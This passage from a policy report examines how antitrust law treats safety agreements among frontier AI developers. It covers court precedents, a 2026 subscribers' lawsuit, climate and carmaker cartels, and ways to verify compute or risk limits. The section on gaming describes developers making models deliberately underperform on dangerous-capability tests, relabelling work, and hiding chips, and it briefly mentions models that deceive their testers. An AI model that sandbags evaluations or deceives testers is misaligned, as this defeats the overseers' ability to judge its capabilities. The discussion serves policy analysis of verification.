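The most important precedent is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). An engineers' association had barred its members from bidding against each other on price. It made a race-to-the-bottom argument that the lowest bidder would skimp on the design and endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this defense without deciding whether the argument was true. It wrote that the rule of reason "does not support a defense based on the assumption that competition itself is unreasonable", and that anyone seeking an exception for dangerous products had to ask Congress.

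The Supreme Court has rejected other agreements between competitors that were defended as serving the public. In 1990 it ruled against lawyers in Washington, D.C., who had refused to take new cases defending poor clients until the city raised their fees. Higher fees might have improved the clients' defense, but the Court held that the boycott was automatically illegal. In 1986, even under the rule of reason, it ruled against a group of dentists who had agreed to withhold X-rays from insurers. The dentists claimed that this protected patients from bad decisions about their treatment.

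The law is this strict partly because almost any cartel can claim a public benefit. In 1980, makers of steel electrical conduit packed a meeting of a fire-safety association with new members, who voted to keep a plastic rival out of its code. Judges are also poorly placed to weigh a higher price against a lower chance of disaster. An anonymous specialist quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) warned that if safety could justify less competition, companies would ask courts to accept many other social goals as justifications too.

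But safety can still matter when it improves competition. In *California Dental Association v. FTC* (1999), the Supreme Court told a lower court to look more carefully at limits on dentists' advertising, because patients have trouble judging dentists' claims and the limits might protect them from misleading ones. Buyers of AI models have the same trouble with developers' claims, so developers could defend a common test that showed which models were safer. That argument would not support a cap on training, which would give buyers no information about the models.

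Informal government approval gives little protection either. In a 1940 case, oil companies that had propped up gasoline prices said that federal officials knew about their scheme, but the Court said that even tacit approval would not have given them immunity. The White House Accord calls for developers to meet regularly to agree on standards, and a president's signature would not by itself make every such agreement lawful. Developers may, however, lobby together for a law that slows all of them down, because the Court has protected joint petitions to the government since 1961.

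### What the research law protects

Congress made it legally safer for rivals to do research together with the National Cooperative Research Act of 1984, which later became the National Cooperative Research and Production Act. Courts must judge joint ventures covered by the act under the rule of reason. If the members notify the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) within 90 days of signing, anyone who sues successfully can recover only actual damages, plus interest and costs. Private antitrust plaintiffs who win usually recover three times their damages, so a venture that did 100 million dollars of harm would owe 100 million in damages instead of 300 million.

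Four developers could therefore set up a joint laboratory to study models that deceive their testers. The act does not cover promises that restrict a member's other research, such as a promise to do less capability research in its own laboratory, unless the restriction is needed to protect the venture's secrets. It also does not cover exchanges of information about prices, costs or sales that the joint research does not require.

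In 2004 Congress extended the limit on damages to cover organizations that set technical standards, but not the companies that sit on their committees.

### Europe's wider exception

EU law is stricter as written. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements that "limit or control production, markets, technical development, or investment". An agreement to cap the pace of AI development would limit technical development, and an agreement to fix safety budgets would control investment.

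The same article allows a restrictive agreement that meets four conditions. The agreement must improve products or promote technical or economic progress, give consumers a fair share of the benefit, contain no unnecessary restrictions, and leave substantial competition in the market. Companies must judge for themselves whether their agreement qualifies, and prove that it does if the European Commission disagrees.

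Joint research between rivals is automatically exempt if they have at most 25 percent of the market together and accept certain limits. The exemption does not cover partners who stop one another from doing independent research in unrelated fields. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) quotes the regulation's rationale that joint research works best when the partners bring complementary skills. The leading developers might well exceed 25 percent together, depending on how the Commission defined the market, and would then have to meet the four conditions case by case.

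European regulators have sometimes accepted an agreement between rivals because it benefits the public. In a decision published in 2000, the Commission allowed makers of almost all the washing machines sold in Europe to stop producing the least efficient models. It expected buyers to recover the higher price through lower electricity bills and society to gain from less pollution. Under guidelines the Commission issued in 2023, rivals can adopt a common sustainability standard at little legal risk if, among other conditions, the process is open, nobody has to join, and members may exceed the standard. The Commission wrote the guidelines mainly for agreements on the environment and working conditions, so developers cannot be sure they cover AI safety.

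Consumers must receive enough of the benefit to make up for what they lose. In 2015 the Dutch competition authority rejected a plan by supermarkets to sell only chicken raised to a higher welfare standard. It found that shoppers valued the improvement at 0.82 euros a kilogram, while the change would cost 1.46 euros. Developers might do better on this test, because a catastrophe would also hurt their customers, but they would need a credible estimate of how much the agreement lowered the risk.

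In 2020 the Dutch authority reported that supermarket chicken now exceeded the standard it had rejected. This is a good example of competition raising standards without an agreement, although the authority was judging the results of its own decision. Shoppers could read a welfare label and campaigners pressed supermarkets to improve, whereas buyers of AI models have no comparable label for the risk of catastrophe.

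### The subscribers' lawsuit

On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's company, also called xAI) and Google in a federal court in northern California. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* says the subscribers are from Florida and California. They pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini and want to represent all paying subscribers in the country.

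The alleged agreement was mostly public. The plaintiffs say Amodei proposed a slowdown on 12 September, and Altman, Musk and Hassabis accepted it the same day. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that the plaintiffs also point to a July statement in which senior employees of several developers described "intense competitive pressure" against slowing down alone. They claim subscribers will be harmed because they will get less for their money if models improve more slowly.

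The plaintiffs don't object to a developer slowing down on its own. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* quotes their argument that the companies may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous". Business Standard's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, SpaceXAI face lawsuit over 'AI slowdown pact'* (2026) reports that they also accept that the companies may ask for regulation or an exemption. Their position closely follows the engineers' case. Without a new law or an exemption, developers would have only unilateral restraint, which in Gan's model harms the careful developer and benefits its rivals.

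The plaintiffs' case has two large gaps. First, section 1 applies only to agreements, and rivals can act alike without agreeing to. Musk wrote that Amodei was right and later that research was unlikely to slow, which is hard to read as a promise. Public statements can still lead to legal action. In 2006 the FTC settled with Valassis, a printer of newspaper coupons, whose chief executive had offered the company's rival a truce on prices during a call with investors. But the FTC relied on a law that only it can enforce, so the subscribers cannot sue under it.

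Second, the plaintiffs have to show that the alleged agreement made their subscriptions worse. OpenAI's September pause followed an incident in its own laboratory, and Google announced a new frontier model less than two weeks after the lawsuit.

Even a weak case can deter developers, because the possible damages are large. Suppose 20 million subscribers pay 20 dollars a month, and a slowdown makes the service worth 5 percent less for a year. Each subscriber loses 12 dollars, for a total of 240 million dollars, which the court would triple to 720 million. Any one of the four companies could have to pay the whole sum, and federal antitrust law gives it no right to make the others contribute.

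The rulings reported so far concern procedure. In October the plaintiffs opposed SpaceXAI's attempt to separate itself from the other defendants and invoke arbitration, according to *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit* (Koenig, 2026). In November the judge refused to separate the company, according to *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026). The ruling keeps the four companies in one case but does not settle whether they agreed to anything.

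### Whether developers need an exemption

Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for one to start work. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that by October, AI companies had asked both Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports that earlier in the year, senators had secured a narrow version in the annual defense bill at one stage of the negotiations.

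Competition officials past and present are mostly skeptical of an antitrust exemption. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* collects their statements. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning it would protect today's leaders from newcomers. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, thinks existing law leaves room for safety work and offered to meet any developer with a concrete concern. Jonathan Kanter, who headed the division under President Biden, said legitimate cooperation needs no exemption because the law doesn't prohibit it. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse.

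These objections are convincing for shared test results and warnings about attacks, but they do not show that a coordinated slowdown is legal. Mondaq notes that a slowdown raises greater concerns than information sharing, and Kanter's distinction between legitimate cooperation and a cartel does not settle which one a slowdown would be. Developers who only want to discuss safety may need no more than clear advice. Existing law is a serious obstacle to a binding agreement to limit the pace of development, and a government that favors such a limit would have to change the law or impose the limit itself.

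Most of the specialists in the Chamber of Commerce's survey rejected a formal exemption but welcomed official guidance. The Chamber did not name them or say how many there were, so the survey illustrates experts' arguments but doesn't measure how widely experts hold them. Several suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department says whether it currently intends to challenge a specific plan. Anthropic had asked for some form of guidance in 2024, according to Felstead. In December 2024, the FTC and the Justice Department withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between rivals.

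Agency guidance describes what the agencies will do, but it does not bind courts, states or private plaintiffs. A favorable letter from the Justice Department would have helped the four companies persuade a judge, but it would not have prevented the subscribers from suing.

### From shared findings to training limits

No American court has yet ruled on a safety agreement between AI developers. The table ranks the main kinds of agreement by probable legal risk. The top and bottom rows follow Mondaq's distinction between sharing technical information and coordinating the pace of development. The order of the middle rows is this report's judgment, based on the cases and statutes above.

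| What rivals agree to do | Risk | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Share safety findings, incidents and methods of attack | Low | American agencies approved similar sharing of cybersecurity threats in 2014 |
| Run joint safety tests or research | Low to moderate | The research law helps, but members may learn one another's plans |
| Follow a common safety standard | Moderate | It can inform buyers, but can also shut out rivals |
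| Spend a minimum amount on safety | High | It fixes part of each rival's budget |
| Limit training or delay releases | Highest | It restricts output or technical development |

The details of an agreement can raise or lower its legal risk. Developers can tell each other about a weakness in their models without revealing when the next model will come out. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, and each remained free to decide what to do with the results. A standard carries less risk if newcomers can help write it and members may exceed it. Felstead also lists an agreement to pause whenever a model fails a dangerous-capability test. This belongs in the last row, although a court might treat a short pause with a clear trigger more leniently than a permanent cap.

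A spending minimum is legally riskier when developers set it as a share of computing power. If each developer must give 25 percent to safety, it can use at most 75 percent for everything else. The AI Futures Project's proposal leaves only 5 percent for capability research, so a court could treat it as a limit on the speed of AI development. A minimum in dollars would restrict output less directly, but large companies could meet it more easily than small ones.

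The agreements with the least legal risk also do the least to reduce racing between developers. Developers can publish safety results with little legal risk, but a speed limit like Gan's and a common minimum like Schmidt and Ockenfels's are among the riskiest agreements in the table. A government could impose either by law, and developers that obeyed would not be making an agreement with one another.

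### German carmakers and cleaner exhaust

The European Commission's 2021 decision on German carmakers shows why regulators distrust technical talks between rivals. Diesel engines produce nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs. A car can remove most of them by injecting a liquid called AdBlue into its exhaust. A bigger tank lets the car inject more AdBlue between refills, but it takes up more space and costs more.

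Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group held regular technical meetings between 2009 and 2014. They agreed on the size of tanks for AdBlue, a fluid used to clean diesel exhaust, and on how far a car should travel between AdBlue refills. The European Commission found that they had the technology to clean exhaust better than the law required but had agreed not to compete on doing so. It fined Volkswagen and BMW a combined 875 million euros. Daimler paid nothing because it had revealed the cartel. This was the Commission's first cartel decision based only on limits to technical development, with no price fixing or division of markets.

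The three companies admitted taking part, but Volkswagen said the plans discussed were never carried out and customers suffered no harm. The Commission did not have to prove otherwise, because European law treats this kind of agreement as harmful by its nature. The case is therefore strong evidence that rivals will sometimes agree to take less care, but it shows little about how much more their cars polluted as a result.

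In an earlier case, in 1969, the US Justice Department accused American carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution controls, and they settled without admitting guilt. In both cases the public breathed the exhaust but had no part in the discussions. AI developers could do the same thing by agreeing that one week of testing is enough. A safety minimum that members may exceed is less dangerous than an agreed maximum, but rivals can privately treat a minimum as a maximum.

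The Commission did accept the carmakers' work on a standard filler neck for the tanks and on quality standards for AdBlue, and it told them so to help other companies cooperate lawfully.

### How the banks' climate pact ended

The Net-Zero Banking Alliance was an agreement to do more than the law required. Forty-three banks founded it in April 2021 with support from the United Nations. Members promised to cut the emissions they financed to net zero by 2050 and to set targets for 2030. Each bank chose its own targets, so the arrangement was a form of pledge and review. At its peak, the alliance had more than 140 members, which held about 40 percent of the world's banking assets.

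In October 2022, nineteen American states began investigating whether the six largest US banks in the alliance were working together to deny credit to fossil-fuel companies. That autumn, a wider coalition of financial firms dropped its link to a UN-backed climate campaign after American banks objected that the campaign's stricter fossil-fuel rules could expose them to lawsuits.

Yet none of the six banks left for two years. All six then left between 6 December 2024 and 7 January 2025, soon after Donald Trump won the presidential election. In late November, Texas and ten other states had sued three large fund managers, claiming that the managers used their shares in coal companies to reduce coal production. The banks also risked losing business with states such as Texas, which refuses many contracts to companies that it believes boycott the oil industry. That threat came from a different law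 and would have existed even if the alliance had been legal under antitrust rules.

Large Canadian and Japanese banks followed. In April 2025 the remaining members loosened the alliance's temperature goal, and HSBC, Barclays and UBS left that summer. The alliance closed in October 2025, although no court had ruled that it broke the law.

The timing suggests that antitrust pressure contributed to the collapse but did not cause it alone. If legal risk had been enough, the American banks would probably have left in 2022. The election made a federal investigation more likely, but it also made climate promises politically riskier and weakened the commercial case for them. Antitrust was clearly more important for a sister alliance of insurers. Munich Re named it as a reason when it left in March 2023, and the alliance closed a year later.

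The public may have lost little when the banks' pact ended. *Business as Usual* (Sastry, Verner and Marques-Ibanez, 2024) compared lending by banks in Europe with and without net-zero commitments. The committed banks cut lending to the polluting industries they had targeted no more than the others did, and their borrowers were no more likely to set climate targets. Legal caution may be part of the reason, since a pact that lets each member choose its own target is easier to defend in court than one that binds them all to the same limit.

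## Whether the climate record applies to AI developers

The climate agreements worked best where members could measure what they had promised to cut and could penalize those that broke the rules or stayed out. Whether AI developers could do the same depends on how similar securing safety investment is to cutting emissions.

| Feature | Climate agreements | Frontier developers | Agreement among developers |
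|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parties | Nearly 200 countries | A handful of companies | Easier |
| Kind of party | States, which no court can force to join | Companies, which a government can fine | Easier by law, harder by private deal |
| Gain from being first | Small | Possibly very large | Harder |
| Speed of change | Decades | Months | Harder |
| Uncertainty about the danger | Measured warming, uncertain tipping points | No agreed estimate | Harder |
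| Leakage | Factories move abroad | Methods and copied models spread | Harder |
| Sanctions | Mostly limits on trade | Chips, cloud services, market access | Easier if governments help |
| Measurement | Tonnes of gas | No agreed unit | Harder |

Having few parties helps coordination because each withdrawal matters more. If four developers contribute equally to a shared effort, one withdrawal removes a quarter of it, compared with half a percent for 200 equal countries. One American law could also bind most of the leading developers, whereas a climate treaty needs each government's consent. A private agreement between developers would face obstacles under competition law, and binding Chinese developers would still take an agreement between states.

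The number of developers may not stay small. Sytsma (2026) points out in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* that once one developer has demonstrated a capability, reproducing it gets cheaper as hardware and algorithms improve and knowledge spreads. If it costs $1 billion to reproduce a model today and the cost halves every year, it will cost about $31 million in five years, which thousands of organizations could afford. Carbon leakage is slower, since a company that wants to escape a carbon price has to build or find a factory elsewhere.

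Governments have a stronger sanction for AI than they had for most greenhouse gases, because frontier training depends on advanced chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that an international agency certify each country's AI rules, and that countries without a certificate be barred from importing these chips. This resembles the Montreal Protocol's ban on trade with countries outside the treaty. The import ban would work only while the chipmaking countries cooperate and uncertified countries cannot make equally good chips.

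The most serious difference between climate and AI is the gain from being first. A country that cuts emissions later than its neighbors may sell a little more steel, but it does not gain lasting control over them. According to an article in War on the Rocks, some arms control agreements rested partly on rivals accepting that they were equals, and a race for a durable monopoly may lack that basis for restraint. This objection applies more to states that seek military dominance than to companies, whose rivals may copy them within months.

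AI also changes too fast for the usual pace of diplomacy. About seven years passed between the signing of the Kyoto Protocol and the Russian ratification that let it take effect. The computing power used to train AI models has doubled roughly every six months since the early 2010s, and at that rate it would grow about 16,000-fold in seven years. Uncertainty about the danger makes delay more likely. In the laboratory games, groups usually failed to avoid the danger when they did not know where the threshold was, and AI developers do not even agree on what to measure.

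### Meeting a 20 percent quota by relabelling

Governments can negotiate over emissions because a tonne of carbon dioxide warms the planet equally wherever it comes from, and officials can estimate a country's total from the fuel it burns. Safety investment has no comparable unit, since a thousand chips used for safety research may improve safety a great deal or not at all.

Suppose an agreement requires developers to use 20 percent of their computing power for safety research. Two developers, A and B, each have 100 units. Each uses 50 to serve customers, 45 for capability research and 5 for safety research.

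A moves 15 units from capability research to new studies of whether its models deceive their testers. B only relabels existing work as safety, including 9 units of training that make its coding agent follow instructions more reliably and 6 units of tests that its engineers already ran on every new model. Both developers now report 50 units for customers, 30 for capability research and 20 for safety. In Gan's models, research speed rises with the square root of computing power, so at any given level of capability A now advances about 18 percent more slowly than before, while B's speed is unchanged.

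B's report is not plainly false, because an agent that follows instructions more reliably is both less likely to delete a customer's files and a better product. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues call this overlap the "safety-capability paradox" in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*. They think developers can separate some safety work from capability research, including work on monitoring tools, incident plans, access controls and shutdown mechanisms. They find alignment research, reliability improvements and methods for supervising very capable models much harder to separate.

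An auditor could give mixed projects partial credit. B would be at 20 percent if the auditor counted all 15 units, 10 percent if it counted a third of them, and 5 percent if it counted none. B knows far more about its own projects than the auditor does and would argue for the highest figure. The auditor could instead count only work that is clearly separate from capability research. That would make cheating harder, but it would also steer money away from alignment research and toward incident plans.

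The AI Futures Project would not sort the projects, because it expects most research to mix safety and capability. Instead, developers would have to publish the code and results of whatever they counted as safety work. B could still relabel its 15 units, but it would be using its own resources on work that also benefited its rivals. However, researchers could not use the company's secret methods in these experiments without revealing them, so they might study less relevant systems. The AI Futures Project therefore suggests starting with a minimum of about 5 percent, which would do little harm even if developers spent all of it on capability. Auditors could approve exceptions to publication, and the minimum could rise to 25 percent once the arrangement worked.

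Climate agreements mostly avoid disputes over what spending counts because they limit emissions, which cause the harm, instead of setting a budget for preventing it. But they have also included spending commitments, and governments and aid groups have argued for years about which loans count toward the $100 billion a year that rich countries promised to poorer ones.

The closest AI equivalent of a tonne of emissions is probably the computing power used to make models more capable. The AI Futures Project would limit this indirectly by setting a minimum for the computing power used to serve outside customers. An auditor would only have to check that the customers and their requests are real. A developer could still get around the rule by paying another company to generate training data with the developer's model and then buying the data back, or by training on records of customers' use. The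 project would forbid both.

### Spending, tests, training limits and risk caps

An agreement could also specify test results, a limit on training, or a maximum level of risk.

| What the agreement specifies | What a verifier would need to see | How a developer could game it |
|---|---|---|
| A share of computing power for safety | Records of all large computing jobs and their purposes | Relabel work it would have done anyway |
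| Passing set tests | The unreleased model and how the company trained it | Train for the test, or make the model underperform |
| A limit on training compute | All large groups of chips, and the training records | Hide chips, or use more efficient methods |
| A cap on assessed risk | Models, research plans, security and internal decisions | Put pressure on the assessors |

A test described as a safety test may mostly measure a model's general ability. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) compared chat models' scores on safety tests with their general ability. Scores on MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, two popular measures of how well a model's answers suit people's preferences, had correlations of 79 and 62 percent with general ability. For comparison, the math sections of two American college entrance exams, which measure much the same thing, have a correlation of about 82 percent.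 A developer could therefore pass such a test just by training a larger model. Not every safety test had this problem, and the models in the study are now old, so negotiators would need to check each test on current models before writing it into an agreement.

Tests for dangerous abilities create the opposite temptation, because a developer wants its model to score badly. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could usually detect deliberate failure. They could train the model further on the tested task to see whether hidden ability emerges, and have AI auditors search the company's research records for signs that it had taught the model to fail. Both checks require much more access than outsiders get when a developer lets them try a finished model.

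A limit on training compute is easier to check because training a frontier model takes a very large number of specialized chips. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, considers rules on such training relatively tractable for this reason. But the limit would have to fall as methods improve. If better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given result every year, after two years a fixed limit would allow models that once needed four times that much computing power. Legal scholars at the Institute for Law & AI use the term "governance misspecification" for cases where a rule relies on a proxy that no longer tracks what the rule was meant to control.

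*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* argues that a lasting halt might have to restrict research on algorithms too. It lists 28 possible ways to verify such restrictions, including whistleblowers, search warrants and reviews of training code. Restricting research is much more intrusive than counting chips, since a promising idea can be written down in a notebook.

Whether limits can be enforced also depends on who might cheat. The AI Futures Project thinks that government-backed auditors with the same access as employees could enforce limits on American companies now. A national government could hide data centers or tamper with equipment, so an agreement between countries would need stronger checks, such as devices that monitor the traffic between chips. The project says these tools still need work. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) describes ten verification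 methods and a way to evade each, which is a reason to combine several.

A cap on assessed risk comes closest to the purpose of an agreement. It would reward a developer for any precaution that works, such as withdrawing a misbehaving model or choosing a safer but more expensive design. It would also slow development most when the danger is greatest. The AI Futures Project gives the example of limiting the existential risk from each company to 1 percent a month, based on a weighted average of several assessors' estimates.

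Suppose three assessors with equal weight put the risk at 0.2, 0.5 and 2 percent. The average is 0.9 percent, so the company may continue. If the third assessor says 2.6 percent instead, the average is 1.1 percent and the company must slow down. Nobody can prove that either figure is wrong, so the company has a strong incentive to pressure the third assessor. A hostile government could use the same vagueness to punish a company it disliked. Bribery and favoritism are easier to spot with a limit on computing power.

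Assessors also lack a way to convert safety work into a risk figure. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) notes that nobody has measured how much a month of safety research lowers the chance of catastrophe. In the paper's scenario, the final model's risk would be 57 times the cap without new safety knowledge, so researchers must halve it almost six times. With all computing power devoted to safety, this takes about 17 months at the assumed productivity and 34 months at half that. The scenario allows only 30 months before a rival catches up, so researchers can meet the cap only at the higher productivity. Committing a fixed share of computing power to safety makes the timetable more predictable but leaves the amount of risk uncertain.

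Limits on computing power would be the most practical of these options for an agreement that had to start soon. The AI Futures Project also recommends starting with simple rules on how companies use their chips and moving toward risk caps as assessors improve. A spending quota could be a useful addition if developers had to publish the work, but a quota on its own would be the easiest option to satisfy without changing anything.

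### How soon someone has to notice

Even a clear limit fails if nobody notices a breach in time. Gan calculates how much time there is in *Agreements Have a Clock*. Two countries pause AI development, with the leader six months ahead, and then the follower secretly starts again. The leader stays paused until it detects this and gets its own program running. It keeps its lead only if

detection delay + restart delay < catch-up time

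When the leader pauses, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, twice the original lead. Before the pause, 81 percent of the follower's progress came from the leader's ideas, and it has less left to learn from them as the gap closes.

However, both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so a secret program that starts later has more computing power and catches up sooner. A program that starts a year into the pause needs only 8.6 months to catch up. Monitors that take ten months to discover a breach would have been fast enough at the start of the pause but are too slow a year later, even though neither country's known capability has changed.

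Faster detection costs more, and Gan asks when the extra cost stops being worthwhile. In the example, each country gets 2.5 if both comply, before paying for monitoring, and 1 if both race. A country that cheats gets 3.2 if the other does not find out in time, and 1 if it does, because the other then resumes racing. A 32 percent chance of detection in time is just enough to deter cheating, since the expected payoff from cheating is then 0.32 × 1 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, the same as from complying. As the catch-up time shrinks, each country must spend more on monitoring to keep that 32 percent chance.

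| Months into the pause | Catch-up time | Payoff from complying, after monitoring costs | Payoff from racing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 1.64 | 1 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.30 | 1 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.04 | 1 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 0.70 | 1 |

The agreement is worth keeping for about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring could extend that to almost 32 months, while doubling it would prevent the agreement from starting. A two-month restart delay would shorten the agreement from 19 months to 11. If the follower also matched the leader's safety research, complying would be safer and the agreement could last 25.5 months, but inspectors would have to decide what counts as safety research.

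Deterrence at this level gives little protection against a government that cheats anyway, because the cheating would succeed 68 percent of the time. Cutting that to 10 percent would take six times as much monitoring, which would cost more than either country gains from the agreement. Deterrence also requires the leader to be willing to race again. If a race carried an 80 percent chance of catastrophe, as it does elsewhere in Gan's scenario, the leader would rather stay paused even after catching the follower cheating. The leader's threat to race would become believable only after about six months of safety research had made racing less dangerous.

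Gan chose the payoffs and costs for illustration, so the dates are not forecasts. The model leaves out false alarms, which could end an agreement that both sides were keeping. It also treats being overtaken as a decisive loss, although in the same scenario the leader would still finish first after a scheduled restart.

Companies would have less time than countries to detect a breach because they are closer together in capability. By Gan's formula, a developer that was three months behind, had as much computing power as the leader and relied on its own research would need about 2.6 months to catch up at the start of a pause, and 1.3 months after a year of pausing. The Montreal Protocol survived about five years of secret CFC-11 production, but an AI agreement could not survive a breach that went undetected for that long. Evaluators stationed inside companies might notice a breach within weeks,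 but only if they could see how each company used its chips.

### Where the comparison misleads

People who want to learn from the climate agreements disagree about which one to copy. Pearls and Irritations' *AI needs its own Paris Agreement* (2026) favors a flexible framework that includes voluntary commitments, though it concedes that AI's output is hard to verify and that software spreads easily. *What AI governance can learn from climate* objects that countries can leave the Paris Agreement without penalty. It would penalize countries for leaving an AI treaty, for example by restricting their access to markets, as the Montreal Protocol does. The climate record supports the second view, since Paris did not restrain the United States before or after it left.

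Both proposals assume that AI safety works like a stable climate, where everyone's efforts add up. Blomquist and colleagues point out that some public goods work differently. Preventing a pandemic depends on the weakest link, because one country's failure to control a disease can harm everyone. Other goods need only one success, such as a discovery that everyone can use.

The climate record makes it look easier than it is to prevent a catastrophe that any one developer could cause. A treaty that covers most emissions still achieves most of the benefit of a complete one, but a pause that covers most developers may fail, because a single developer outside it could still cause the catastrophe. The record also makes safety research look harder to secure than it is. Countries often have to pay for their own emission cuts year after year, but a developer can publish a better method once and every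 other developer can use it.

Several writers think AI is the harder problem. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) attributes the success of the Montreal Protocol to clear science, available substitutes and money for poorer countries. It adds that AI moves faster, involves more varied parties and has more immediate effects on competition. Developers have no safer product ready to replace frontier models. But the treaty helped bring about the substitutes for CFCs, and a limit on risk might similarly give developers a reason to look for safer designs.

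A paper from the Hoover Institution argues that verification is harder for AI than for earlier technologies with both civilian and military uses, and that AI's benefits will make restraint politically hard to sustain. The first argument is stronger. Fossil fuels are also very useful, and governments have still restricted them somewhat. But a country reveals few secrets when it reports its emissions, whereas inspecting an AI developer could reveal the methods that keep it ahead of competitors.

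The best argument that AI is an easier case than climate is that the people who cause the danger can see it quickly. Most of the harm from a tonne of carbon dioxide comes decades later and falls on other people. The Hugging Face break-in helped persuade Amodei to call for a slower pace two months later. According to AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, after incidents with their own models, OpenAI and Anthropic both officially recognized the danger of accelerating blindly. Small accidents could therefore build support for an agreement, which gradual warming rarely does, unless the first serious accident is so severe that it leaves no chance to reach one.

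The lack of a natural unit may matter less than it seems. Käte Hamburger Kolleg Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* argues that most nuclear proliferation crises were disputes about where the line between peaceful and dangerous uses was, a line that some people consider clear for nuclear technology but not for AI. Governments settled on instruments they could all accept, which were not always the most reliable ones. Climate negotiators likewise had to choose how many tonnes of carbon dioxide to count for a tonne of methane, and the answer depends on whether they look 20 or 100 years ahead. Developers could agree on an equally imperfect way to count computing power, but they would have to revise it far more often.
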